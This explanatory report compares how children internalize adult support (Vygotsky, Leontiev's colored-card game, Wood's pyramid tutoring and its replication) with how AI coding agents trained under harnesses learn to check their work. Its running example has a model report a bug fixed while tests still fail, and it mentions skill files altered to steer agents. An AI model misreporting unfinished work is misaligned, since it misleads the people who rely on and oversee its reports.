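# How External Supports Become Internal in Children and in AI Agents

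## The question and the terms it needs

Internalization is a change after which a learner does something without the outside support it first needed. In psychology the idea goes back to Lev Vygotsky, who worked on it in the Soviet Union in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now pursue something similar. They have a language model, a program that continues text, work inside a supporting program or under a supporting prompt, train it on the work it did there, and then remove the support. For both child and model, we can ask under what conditions structure imposed by others becomes internal to the learner, and whether it then becomes harder to see and to remove.

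Children and AI agents can both learn to check a result before declaring a task finished. When a nine-year-old finishes her subtraction homework, a parent has her add the answer to the number she subtracted, to see whether she gets the number she started with. For some weeks she checks only because the parent asks, but later she may check in a classroom where nobody asks. A coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs software. Its model changes some code and reports that the bug is fixed. A program intercepts the report, runs the tests, finds two failures and sends the model back to work. If developers train the model on enough sessions like this, it may come to run the tests where no program forces it to.

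Commercial AI products include examples of both external and internal supports. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users attach hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session. In one example from Anthropic's guide, a hook runs when the model tries to stop, and a second model judges whether all the requested tasks are complete. If they are not, the first model must continue, with the second model's reason as its next instruction. Anthropic writes that a later model, Claude Opus 5, verifies its own work without being told to, and advises developers to delete instructions to verify.

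### Words for the support and for what it supports

A language model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Its *context* is the text it is currently reading, such as instructions, conversation, files, and the output of commands. The weights persist between sessions, but the context is lost when a session ends unless a program saves it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model by itself answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls.

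A *harness* is the program around a language model that calls it repeatedly, keeps state, supplies tools and enforces steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself; active management of the context; and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. A program that blocks a premature "finished" meets the last condition, but a prompt asking the model to check its work does not, because the model may ignore it. De Macedo adds that a harness is engineering around the model and does not modify it. Internalization does modify the model, so that it does for itself what the harness did.

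A *skill file* holds written instructions for a kind of task, and the harness loads it into the agent's context when needed. For example, it could include the request "Run the tests before you report." The checking routine can be in the harness, a skill file or the weights, much as a child may rely on a parent, a reminder card or a habit.

Engineers and psychologists use *scaffold* differently. This report uses the psychologists' sense, which is temporary support that lets a learner finish a task it could not yet finish alone. Hugging Face uses the word for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that a model works from, and "harness" for the layer that runs the model, though it acknowledges that many people call everything except the model a harness. A harness is a scaffold in the psychologists' sense only if someone intends to remove it, and most commercial harnesses are permanent.

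A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. In the example, it would contain the first change to the code, the announcement, the two failed tests and the repair. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes such records as a debugging aid, an audit log and, where people consent, training material. The last use matters most here because the record includes steps that a harness forced, and a model can learn from them.

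*Coherence* means steady conduct across steps and situations, such as keeping to a plan, checking work, and applying the same rule to like cases. In an account of agents that build whole applications over several hours, Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for what models tend to lose as their context fills up. Conduct can be coherent without being correct. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, follows a consistent rule but often gets the wrong answer. Coherent conduct also need not come from the learner. If a hook triggers a check every time a model tries to stop, an observer who sees only the finished work cannot tell that model from one that has the habit of checking. Liu accordingly treats capability as a property of the model and harness together. This is sensible for a buyer who wants a working agent, but finding out what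 the model has internalized requires separating it from the harness.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalization more strictly. It starts from a model with weights θ and a slow procedure P that calls this model, potentially many times, to reach an answer. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if, for every input x, the new model gives the same output as the slow procedure, h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x), in less time. The paper's everyday example is a learner driver who first attends to each pedal and later drives without thinking about the steps. The definition suits calculation that a model first writes out and later does at once. It fits the checking routine poorly, because an agent that has learned to run the tests unprompted may need as many steps as it did under the hook. The broader definition, in which the learner only has to manage without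 the support, covers both cases.

### How training changes the weights

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training shifts those probabilities by adjusting the model's weights in many small steps.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies examples for the model to imitate. When the examples are trajectories, each turn t pairs a context c_t with a recorded response y_t. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded responses more probable, by minimizing −Σ log p(y_t | c_t) over all turns of all trajectories. If the records show a test run just before each "finished", the model becomes more likely to run a test at that point. But if every record also contains a visible order to check, the model may learn only to check when ordered to. To avoid this, *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent that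 privately reviews each response before it takes effect and can replace a premature completion with code that checks the work. The record keeps the check and its result but omits the review.

*Reinforcement learning* can train a model without an example to copy. The model attempts tasks many times, and each attempt receives a reward, say 1 if the program it writes passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. If a model happens to check its work in one attempt out of ten, and those attempts pass more often, checking will become more common even though nobody demonstrated it and no harness enforced it. A model that checks its work unprompted may therefore never have had an outside support for checking.

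### Three claims and the tests that separate them

People who praise a support often conflate three claims: that the support improved performance, that the improvement lasted after the support was removed, and that the support caused the lasting improvement. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A child may do better with a parent present but lose the gain as soon as the parent leaves. Or she may keep checking her work after the parent leaves because her teacher drilled the class in it that same month.

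Comparing scores on similar tasks with and without a support is enough to show whether it helps. Showing that the benefit lasts requires a *removal test*, which measures performance after the support is taken away. For a child, working "alone" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the parent leaves but the child keeps the pencil. For an agent, the term needs a definition, since a model with no harness answers once and stops. A removal test on an agent takes away the support under study and leaves a minimal harness in place. Claude Code has a setting that comes close, called "bare mode" in Anthropic's glossary, which by default starts a session without hooks, skill files or the project's standing instructions. Leftover supports can spoil the test, whether they are a note in the project folder telling agents to run the software tests or a parent listening from the next room.

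Developers already run informal removal tests. The engineer behind Anthropic's application-building harness worked on the principle that every component encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do on its own, and removed components one at a time to see what happened. When Anthropic released a stronger model during that work, the engineer dropped the component that had split the job into short stages. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for the company's newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. These results are good reasons to remove the old supports, but they are not evidence that the supports taught the models anything, because the models had also changed in other ways.

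Testing the causal claim requires a control, which is a learner that gets equal training without the support. For a model, the control has the same starting weights, tasks and amount of training, but never uses the harness. Children also improve through practice and as they grow older, so their control is a comparable group who do the same sums over the same weeks without a parent prompting them.

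A *return test* helps to interpret the result of the removal test. It restores the support after training and measures the score again. If the score jumps, the learner still lacks something that the support supplies. If the score doesn't change, the support has become redundant and may even be a hindrance. Anthropic's advice on Opus 5 describes a case where old instructions to verify make the model verify too much, and deleting them saves text without lowering quality. The return test also reveals damage, because a learner that scores badly alone and now scores badly with the support too has lost something in training.

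A *transfer test* uses tasks of a kind that training did not include. It can show whether a child who checks her subtraction by adding also checks her division by multiplying, or whether an agent that learned to run tests on code also rereads a spreadsheet before handing it over, where no test suite exists. Success on familiar tasks could come from a very narrow rule, such as "after editing this sort of file, type this command". Coherence requires more than that, because it includes treating like cases alike.

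### The retained share

A single number helps when comparing cases as different as a homework table and a training run. The *retained share* is the learner's unsupported gain after training, divided by the gain the support gave before training:

retained share = (alone after training − alone before training) ÷ (with support before training − alone before training)

The measure is this reference's own yardstick and not an established statistic. An invented example shows how it works.

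| Condition | Tasks correct |
|---|---|
| Alone, before training | 40% |
| With the support, before training | 60% |
| Alone, after training with the support | 55% |
| Alone, after equal training without the support | 48% |

Before training, the support was worth 20 points. After training, the learner scores 15 points higher alone than it used to, so the retained share is 15/20 = 0.75. This share overstates how much of the support has moved inside. As the last row shows, equal training without the support would have brought the learner to 48% anyway, which accounts for 8 of the 15 points. The support can account for only the other 7, or 7/20 = 0.35 of its original worth.

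The number has weaknesses. It can exceed 1, since training may teach more than the support supplied. A final score of 65%, for example, would give 1.25. The number is also erratic when the support helped little. With a supported score of 42%, the denominator is 2, so a one-point change in the final score due to chance moves the share by 0.5. Sample size matters too. If each score in the table came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the 7-point difference (its typical chance variation) would be about 7 points. With 1,000 tasks each, it would be a little over 2.

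The 15 points might come from a model that writes better code at the first attempt but still never checks it. To show that checking has become internal, one has to count how often the model in the trajectories checks its code before it reports "finished".

### Two worries about order that has moved inside

Internalized order may be harder to inspect than external supports. A skill file is ordinary prose, so, as Liu points out, the people responsible for a field of work can review the procedure in it and change it by editing the file, with no retraining. Nobody can read a habit directly from the weights, so an observer has to infer it from conduct, and trajectories only cover situations that somebody has tried. But external supports can also be hard to inspect. Liu warns of proprietary harnesses that outsiders can hardly examine, session summaries too opaque to audit, and skill files altered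 to steer later behavior. A fair comparison therefore has to consider supports as people actually run them.

The other worry is that internalized order is harder to remove. A developer can turn off Claude Code's hooks with one line in a settings file, except for those an organization has imposed centrally. Hugging Face draws the same contrast for prompts. A developer can replace a bad prompt in a finished product at once, but a bad prompt during training shapes what the model learns, and fixing it means training again. Even a habit of checking may need to be removed. The child may have learned to check a sum by repeating it in the same way, and so repeats the same mistake. The agent may have learned to rely on a test suite that its owners have since abandoned. Unlike a parent, a developer who kept an earlier version of the weights can restore it, but the model then loses everything else it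 learned in the same training.

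## Vygotsky and Leontiev, 1928 to 1934: how outer signs become inner ones

Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) trained in law and literature and moved to Moscow in 1924 to work as a psychologist. With two colleagues, Alexander Luria and Aleksei Leontiev, he developed a theory of how children gain control over their own memory, attention and thinking. He died of tuberculosis at 37. Much of what English readers know of the theory comes from *Mind in Society* (1978), which four American editors assembled from his manuscripts. Two of them, Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner, warn in the introduction that he gives almost no raw data and that most of the experiments were students' pilot studies. Leontiev's experiment with colored cards is an exception, because he published the rules, the questions, the scores and some of the children's answers.

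### From two people to one

Vygotsky called his central claim the general genetic law of cultural development, using "genetic" to mean "developmental". In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, a chapter of the same book, Vygotsky (1978) wrote that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. He applied the law to voluntary attention, deliberate memory and concept formation.

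His example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and her hand stays outstretched. At this stage she is only trying to grasp it. Her mother takes the movement as a request and comes to help, so it now means something to the mother, though not yet to the baby. Later the child links the movement to her mother's response and aims it at her mother instead of the object. The movement also becomes simpler, since the child no longer has to grasp anything.

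Control over attention can at first be divided between two people in the same way. In *The development of voluntary attention in the child*, Leont'ev (the translator's spelling of his name) describes a child who tires of a book but goes on reading because an adult promises a reward. The child does the reading while the adult arranges the stimulus that sustains it, since the book itself has become no brighter or more interesting. Attention becomes voluntary, in Leont'ev's sense, when the child arranges such stimuli for herself. He compares this to a Chinese postman who carries a feather, a piece of coal and some pepper on a rod to remind himself to fly like a bird and run as if over hot coals.

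Historians trace Vygotsky's law to the French psychologist Pierre Janet. *A gentler, softer version of Vygotsky's genetic law* (Schmolze, 1999) quotes a 1931 text in which Vygotsky supports the law with findings by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget had observed that children argue with one another before they reflect. A child first gives reasons because a playmate disputes what she says, and only later tests her reasons alone.

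The wording doesn't explain what form a mental function takes between people before it exists in anyone's head, as Veresov (2010) points out in *Forgotten Methodology*. Veresov answers that the social relation itself becomes the function, but only if the relation involves conflict. He relies on Vygotsky's word "category", which in the Russian theater of the time meant a dramatic clash. His example is a quarrel with a friend that a person goes over alone the next morning, with regret. This account fits Piaget's arguing children well but fits pointing poorly, since the mother simply helps. The promise of a reward involves no clash either.

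### Signs and double stimulation

People rarely control their own minds by direct effort. They tie a knot to remember an errand or draw lots to reach a decision. Vygotsky called such activity *mediated* because the person puts something between herself and the task. Tools also mediate, but a tool changes the outside world, as an axe changes a tree, while a sign such as the knot affects only the person who uses it.

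Vygotsky's group studied how children take up signs with a method that Leonid Sakharov, in *Methods for investigating concepts*, calls the "functional procedure of double stimulation". The experimenter set the child a hard task and then provided a second set of objects with no fixed role in it. The child could ignore the objects, play with them or turn them into signs, and the observers cared more about what the child did with them than about the score. In one version, which Luria describes in *The Child and his Behavior*, a child had to press the right keys on a keyboard and was given extra cards to stand beside the keys as markers. The youngest children could neither invent such an aid nor master one that the experimenter proposed.

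Vygotsky and Luria asked children to record some numbers and gave them paper, cord and hunters' lead shot. Children in their first school years tried to build the numerals out of shot, which rolled all over the table. Preschoolers, who did not yet know numerals, chose more efficient ways to record the numbers. Leont'ev interprets the schoolchildren's attempts as part of a phase in which a newly learned sign system influences the child too strongly.

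Vygotsky defined internalization as "the internal reconstruction of an external operation". He chose "reconstruction" because he thought that an operation changes its structure and its laws when it moves inward. Leont'ev gives the example of a lecturer who begins with a thick sheaf of notes in colored inks and ends with a few slips of paper that she hardly glances at. On this view, the experienced lecturer has a different and shorter way of keeping to her plan, rather than a mental picture of the old notes that she reads from. Vygotsky added that many functions never move inward and remain at the stage of external signs, though summaries of his theory often omit this.

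A small child memorizes without external aids, an older child uses them, and an adult again seems to manage without them. Vygotsky insisted that the adult has not returned to the starting point, and he compared development to a spiral. This makes the theory hard to test, because an adult who uses internal signs may look exactly like one who simply has a better memory.

### The forbidden-colors game

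Leont'ev adapted an old children's game in which the players must not say "black", "white", "yes" or "no". The experimenter asked 18 questions in a conversational tone, seven of them about colors, and the child had to answer each promptly in one word. The first round had no other rules. In the second, the child could win only by never naming the same color twice and never naming either of two forbidden colors, usually green and yellow. The questions were designed to prompt forbidden answers, as when "What colors can leaves be?" prompts "green".

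In the third round the forbidden colors were usually blue and red. The experimenter laid out nine colored cards and said they would help the child win, but did not explain how. A good method is to put the blue and red cards aside, consult the rest before answering, and turn over each card once its color has been used. If a child did not find a method, the experimenter explained it and played a fourth round, with black and white forbidden. For these children, Leont'ev generally used the fourth-round score as the score with cards.

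Thirty people took part. The table gives the average number of wrong answers to the seven color questions. The last column, calculated from Leont'ev's averages, shows the proportion by which errors fell when people had the cards.

| Age | People | Errors without cards | Errors with cards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 7 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 8–9 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 10–13 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 90% |
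| 22–27 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 57% |

The cards could hinder the youngest children. One five-year-old said that the sky was white, and only then looked for the white card, which he kept in his hand. Pointing to it, he said that exercise books were white, and then that balls were white too. He could recite both rules but still thought he had won. Another child, asked how the cards might help more, suggested building a house with them, then putting them in a circle. After several more hints, this child found the proper method and made no mistakes in the next round.

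Nastya, who was thirteen, made four errors without cards and one with them. She put the forbidden colors aside, spread out the others and turned them over as she went. She made her one error with the cards when she answered without looking at them first, calling balls grey after she had already called houses grey. The cards also led her to give false answers. With red forbidden, she said that tomatoes were green and flags were black. Leont'ev observed that in the early school years some children followed the rules perfectly but gave nonsensical answers, because they named whatever color was available and ignored the question.

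### What the parallelogram can support

Leont'ev plotted correct answers against age, with one line for each condition. Without cards, the average score out of seven rose slowly among the children, from 3.1 to 3.7 to 3.9, and then jumped to 5.6 in adults. With cards, the averages for the same groups were 3.4, 5.5, 6.7 and 6.4. The lines start close together, move apart in the school years and come together again in adulthood, a shape he compared to a parallelogram. He saw three stages in it: preschoolers cannot yet use the cards as signs, schoolchildren depend on them, and in adults the signs have "grown in", so the physical cards add little.

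General growth in memory and self-restraint could also explain these figures. Leont'ev compared different people of different ages, and a 25-year-old differs from a six-year-old in many ways besides her use of signs. Adults might therefore make fewer errors without cards even if they do not use inner signs, and the averages alone cannot show whether they do. Vygotsky saw this problem and wrote that an older child may remember more than a younger one because the organic basis of memory has matured or because she has learned better methods, and that only psychological analysis can show which.

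The lines also converge on the right because adults averaged only 1.4 errors without cards, so cards could save them 1.4 at most. The cards removed 57% of the adults' errors, about the same proportion as for the eight- and nine-year-olds, so by this measure adults still gained a good deal from an external aid. The groups are also tiny. With cards, the eight adults made about five errors in total and the eight older children about two, a difference that one distracted adult could produce.

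Practice is another problem, because people normally played without cards first. It can hardly explain the whole pattern, since the five- and six-year-olds had the same practice and barely improved. But it may have made the cards seem more helpful than they were in the older groups. Some children also had an extra round and an explanation.

A more serious problem for a theory of internalization is that nobody in the experiment learned to use the cards and then had to play without them. The adults had no history with colored cards, so whatever they had internalized came from years of using other signs, such as words, lists and written sums. A removal test would have needed two groups of eight-year-olds, one playing with cards for some weeks and the other playing without them for the same period, after which both groups would play a round without cards.

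The adults' use of the cards gave Leont'ev better evidence. One woman laid out all nine and never touched them, but said afterwards that they had helped: "I looked at them and saw which I could mention and which not." She was marking off the used colors in her head while looking at the cards. Other adults displayed only the forbidden colors and kept track of the used ones mentally. In these cases the operation is partly external and partly mental, as one would expect if signs do move inward. The cases do not show that the mental part began as an external one. Leont'ev argued that it must have, since a single process could hardly be mediated in one part and direct in the other, but that is an assumption of the theory rather than an observation.

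One way to remove the effect of age is to compare adults who differ in schooling. Luria tried this on expeditions to Soviet Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, when collective farming and literacy classes were rapidly changing village life. The theory predicted that people drawn into the new life would shift from direct to mediated remembering. According to Cole (1984), in *The zone of proximal development*, the memory studies gave no clearly interpretable result. Performance changed markedly only at relatively high levels of education, and people in every group used mediated recall for some items. Cole also faults the tests, which Luria had brought from European psychology while knowing little about Uzbek adults' daily activities.

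René van der Veer later replicated the forbidden-colors game. His chapter, "The forbidden colors game: An argument in favor of internalization?", appeared in *Reconstructing the mind* (van der Veer, van IJzendoorn and Valsiner, 1994), a book on whether classic studies of development can be repeated. Its title rephrases Leont'ev's conclusion as a question.

### Speech that turns inward

Words are the signs children use most, and Vygotsky thought one could hear them becoming internal as children talked. His colleague Rosa Levina put a piece of candy out of reach in a cupboard and gave four- and five-year-olds stools and a stick. One girl of four and a half talked almost throughout. She asked whether it was really the candy, considered the other stool, tried it and said it would not work. Then she said "I could use the stick" and knocked the candy down. The children's talk first described the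 situation, then turned to possible solutions, and finally became part of carrying one out.

Vygotsky distinguished three kinds of speech. Social speech is directed at other people. *Private speech*, which he and Piaget called egocentric speech, is what a child says aloud to herself. Inner speech is silent. He held that each kind grows out of the one before, and that private speech shifts from following an action to preceding it. A small child draws something and then says what it is, while an older child says what she will draw and then draws it. Once the words come before the action, they can guide it. A child who would earlier have asked an adult what to do can now ask herself.

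Piaget had described the same talk but explained it differently. He thought small children talk past their listeners because they cannot yet take another person's point of view. He also thought this talk does little to help them with what they are doing and dies out as they become more social. Vygotsky thought it continues silently. Both theories predict that private speech will stop being audible, so observing this cannot show which theory is right.

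Vygotsky looked for cases where his account and Piaget's predict different results. If private speech helps a child to think, she should produce more of it when a task becomes harder, and his group found that she did. Piaget's account does not obviously explain this increase. In another test, the experimenters placed children among deaf or foreign-speaking playmates. Vygotsky (1934) reported in *Thinking and Speech* that the children's private speech fell sharply, which should not happen if such speech merely reflects indifference to listeners. He concluded that private speech begins as a form of social speech and has not yet fully separated from it.

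The second result seems to conflict with another of his observations. When the experimenter left the room or stopped answering, children immediately switched from asking for help to talking to themselves. Losing a listener therefore increased private speech in this setting but reduced it among deaf playmates. The settings do differ, because a child left without help halfway through a problem has an urgent use for words, while a child among deaf playmates may have no problem to solve. But the theory needs to include an explanation like this. Without one, almost any change in the amount of talk could count as evidence for it.

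Some evidence that private speech helps children control themselves comes from attempts to prevent it. Levina's attempts either failed or made the child "freeze up", and Vygotsky reports that some young children could not finish a task if they were not allowed to talk. Preventing speech is closer to a causal test than counting words, because it removes the suspected support. But an order to keep quiet also gives a small child another rule to remember, and that alone could impair her performance. Comparing talkative children with quiet ones can mislead for a different reason. If hard tasks prompt private speech, the children who talk most may be the ones struggling most, so the talk can look useless or even harmful when it is helping them.

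Later memory research supports part of this account of development. Between about five and ten, children increasingly name items to themselves, unprompted, when they have to remember them. Leontiev's averages could not distinguish this kind of change in method from growth in memory. The later research does not establish that the naming began as conversation.

### The zone of proximal development

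If functions begin between people, a test that a child takes alone will miss those that are still becoming internal. Vygotsky asks us to imagine two ten-year-olds who, working alone, can both solve problems up to the level of an average eight-year-old. An ordinary test would score them the same. The examiner then helps each child by asking leading questions or starting a solution for the child to finish, and now one solves problems at a twelve-year-old's level and the other at a nine-year-old's. The *zone of proximal development* is the distance between what a child can solve independently and what she can solve with guidance from an adult or with more capable peers. It is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

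The zone has an upper limit. A child who is stuck on a sum may understand at once when the teacher works it on the blackboard, but no number of demonstrations will teach her higher mathematics. Teaching below the zone also fails. Schools for children with intellectual disabilities had noticed that their pupils were weak at abstract thought, so they taught them only with concrete objects. Vygotsky argued that this made the weakness worse by suppressing what little abstract thinking the children had. He concluded that good teaching runs ahead of development. Psychologists in the 1970s connected this idea with the metaphor of scaffolding.

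Vygotsky also predicted that what a child can do today with help, she will be able to do tomorrow by herself. The zone corresponds to the denominator of the retained share, which is the gain that support gives before training, and he expected the child to keep all of that gain in time. As evidence he cited the American researcher Dorothea McCarthy, who found that what children could do only with guidance or in groups at three to five, they could do alone at five to seven. This finding supports the zone as a forecast, but it does not show that the guidance produced the later ability. Two years of growth might have produced it without any help, and Vygotsky mentions no comparison group of children who went without guidance.

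The measurement also depends on how the examiner helps, and Vygotsky allowed anything from a single leading question to a complete demonstration that the child then repeats. An examiner who gives more help will find a wider zone in the same child, so the four years and the one year can be compared only if both children had the same kind and amount of help.

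## The scaffolding experiments, 1975 to 1978, and their 2025 replication

Vygotsky left open how much help an examiner should give a child, and when. In the 1970s the British psychologist David Wood developed a scale for measuring that help. He designed a wooden puzzle that young children could not solve alone, watched adults teach it to them, and ranked each instruction by how much it left the child to do. This work led to the term "scaffolding" and to a rule many teachers still learn, which is to give more help when a child fails and less when she succeeds.

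### The pyramid and its tutor

The finished puzzle is a stepped pyramid of 21 blocks, with five square levels of four blocks each and a single block on top. The lowest level is about nine inches across. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, describes how to build a level. The child pushes a peg on one block into a hole in another, and if both blocks face the right way, two half-pegs meet to form a new peg. She joins the other two blocks so that two half-holes meet, then fits one pair into the other. The same steps work on every level, so a child who has grasped them on one can use them on the other four. Many mistakes are possible, though, because every peg fits every hole and every level will sit on any other.

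*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how one tutor taught this puzzle to 30 children aged three, four and five. She was to let each child do as much as possible alone, and to offer help in words before she touched the blocks. The three-year-olds often ignored what she said, and she spent much of her effort luring them into the task and keeping them there. She mostly prompted and corrected the four-year-olds in words, while the five-year-olds needed her mainly to check what they had built.

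Even the youngest children could recognize a good construction before they could make one. Wood reports that after a demonstration, three-year-olds usually took apart an attempt that looked different from the model, but almost never one that matched it. A tutor can therefore work with a child who already knows roughly what to build and only needs to learn how.

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) described scaffolding as a tutor taking over the parts of a task that are beyond the child, so that the child can concentrate on the rest. They expected the child to need less help each time. Stone (1998) notes in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* that builders, by contrast, need the same scaffold again for the next similar house.

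They listed six functions of a tutor:

- *Recruitment* means getting the child interested, for instance by handing her two blocks that fit together.
- *Reduction in degrees of freedom* means shrinking the task. Some mothers in Wood's studies rested a hand over a block to hide it until the child needed it.
- *Direction maintenance* means keeping the child on the goal, as when she starts using the blocks as cars and the tutor asks what comes next on the pyramid.
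- *Marking critical features* means pointing out what matters, such as that a block is too small for the place where the child has put it.
- *Frustration control* can be as simple as treating a mistake as an easy one to make.
- *Demonstration* often means finishing neatly what the child has half done, so that she can copy a tidier version of her own attempt.

Recruitment, direction maintenance and frustration control have more to do with the child's willingness to go on than with her grasp of the puzzle.

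All 30 children worked with the tutor. There was no comparison group that spent the same time with the blocks but without a tutor, so while the paper can describe good tutoring, it cannot show that the tutoring taught the children anything they would not have learned by playing.

### More help after failure, less after success

Wood called tutoring *contingent* when the amount of help depended on how the child had responded to the previous help. He ranked help in five levels, from least to most controlling.

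| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages in general words | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Names a specific step | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Also indicates the material | Points to the blocks needed |
| 4 | Prepares the blocks | Turns a pair so that the hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins two pairs while the child watches |

Suppose a tutor begins at level 2 and asks a girl to get four big blocks. She picks up two and stops. That counts as a failure, so the tutor moves to level 3 and points to the other two, which the girl fetches. After this success, the tutor drops back to level 2 and says, "Now put two of them together." The girl pushes a peg into a hole, but one block is the wrong way round, so the half-pegs do not meet. The tutor points to the half-pegs (level 3), but the girl turns the block that was already the right way round. The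 tutor then lines up the two blocks and leaves the girl to push them together (level 4), which she does. For the second pair, the tutor goes back to pointing. If all goes well, the tutor will have little to say by the third layer of the pyramid.

Wood and David Middleton first tested the idea in 1975 with mothers and their four-year-olds. The mothers learned to build the pyramid and then taught their children however they liked, knowing that the children would later have to build it alone. The researchers counted a mother's response as contingent if she gave more help after a failure or less after a success. Children whose mothers responded contingently more often could build more of the pyramid alone.

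The finding is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. A child who listens and responds clearly makes it easier for her mother to judge the next step, and might have done well under any teacher. Wood conceded in a 2002 lecture, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, that the early studies never looked in detail at differences among the children, and that some made extraordinary progress under teaching that was far from contingent.

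### Thirty-two children in four groups

Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton published an experiment in 1978 designed to separate the effect of the teaching from that of the child. An experimenter taught 32 three-year-olds to build the pyramid, eight in each of four conditions. In the contingent condition, she adjusted her help by one level, up or down, according to the child's last result. In the demonstration condition, she always showed the next step, and in the verbal condition, she only talked. In the "swing" condition, she alternated between the most and the least explicit help, whatever the child did. Each child then worked on the puzzle alone, which makes this a removal test.

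The contingent group did significantly better than the other three. Hendrick's essay *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives the effects as between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. Few teaching methods have effects nearly that large. If scores followed a bell curve, even the smaller figure would mean that the average child in the contingent group outscored more than 999 in 1,000 of the children she was compared with.

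Stone calls the results ambiguous because nobody measured what the children could do before the lesson. Without that baseline, no one can calculate a retained share either. And if one experimenter taught every child, the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of her energy, since she may have been livelier when using the method her colleagues expected to work best.

### The replication

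The experiment became part of the standard case for scaffolding, but no one repeated it directly for more than forty years. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four conditions. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they had results. According to Hendrick, they rebuilt the puzzle and the original coding scheme, trained several tutors, worked at 26 locations, and used coders who did not know which condition they were watching.

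Children who had contingent instruction did no better alone than the others. Smit and colleagues looked at how much the children built, how efficiently, and how independently, and found no advantage on any of these. Lessons took about as long as in 1978. The tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, against 70% in the original by the team's count, so sloppier tutoring cannot easily explain the difference. (Wood's own figure for the 1978 experimenter, in his 1986 chapter, is about 85% for the contingency rules. If that is the right comparison, the new tutors were less faithful to the method than the old one.)

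Sample size explains much of the disagreement. With eight children in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two averages by half a standard deviation. With about 71, as in the replication, the typical shift is a sixth of a standard deviation. The replication would very likely have detected an effect even a quarter as large as the smallest one from 1978. It might have missed a benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation, although Hendrick reports that the team's Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data, strongly favored no difference.

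The original contingent group also seems to be the odd one out. Scores in the other three conditions were nearly the same in both studies, but the eight children who had contingent teaching in 1978 made far more attempts at the puzzle than the children in the new study. Hendrick suggests that they may have been keener or more confident, which random assignment cannot rule out with groups of eight. The way the experimenter taught them could also have made them more active. Either way, following the contingent teaching rule was not enough to reproduce their high number of attempts.

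### What the null result leaves standing

The replication is strong evidence against the claim that adjusting help move by move according to this rule makes three-year-olds much better at this puzzle than cruder teaching does. It does not show whether the children learned from their tutors, because all four groups had instruction and may have gained equally from it. Testing that would require a fifth group that got the blocks but no lesson.

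The experiment also did not vary most of what Wood, Bruner and Ross meant by scaffolding. It compared only ways of choosing the next level of help, and a tutor in any of the four conditions could win a child's interest or calm her down. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding works less well than people believed, but does not say that it fails altogether. Smit adds that teachers received it as a simple step-by-step plan, although much depends on timing and dose.

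Some defenses of the rule are weaker. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention and varied widely in language, and that a problem with shared attention might explain the missing effect. That may be so, but the 1978 children were also three years old. Wood, replying to Smit, said that the "ecology of infants" had changed a great deal. One could explain away almost any failed replication this way without saying which change matters. The similar scores in the other three conditions also count against Wood's explanation, since a general change in small children should have affected those scores too.

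Wood had doubts about the rule long before the replication. The rule specifies how much to help but not when, and by 2002 he no longer thought there was a general answer to when. A child who sits still may be stuck or thinking. The problem became more serious when he tried to build contingent tutoring into software, because a programmer has to decide in advance how long the program should wait. Commercial programs intervened after a fixed time or number of attempts. He and Heather Wood instead let learners ask for help, but then faced the general finding that children who know less are also less likely to ask for help when they need it.

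Other experiments favor adjusted help, though they have weaknesses too. Stone describes one by Pacifici and Bearison (1991), who tested 29 three-year-olds on puzzles before and after a session with an adult. The 20 who worked with an experimenter, who adjusted her help by rule, improved more than the nine who worked with their mothers. But an experimenter differs from a mother in more than the timing of her help. Day and Cordon (1993) compared two groups of 32 third-graders on a balance-scale task, and those who had scaffolded instruction learned faster and retained more. This is better evidence, but the children were about five years older than Smit's. Adjusted help may suit pupils who can already keep a goal in mind and use a hint. Nobody has yet tested this with a replication as large as the one on three-year-olds.

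### How scaffolding became attached to Vygotsky

Wood, Bruner and Ross did not mention Vygotsky, though many teachers learn scaffolding as the practical side of his zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and with help. Bruner knew Vygotsky's work well, having written the introduction to the 1962 English translation of *Thought and Language*, but Stone credits Courtney Cazden with making the connection explicit in 1979. Cazden also extended the metaphor from one adult helping one child to the classroom, where she saw repeated rounds of question and answer as a temporary support for learning how lessons work.

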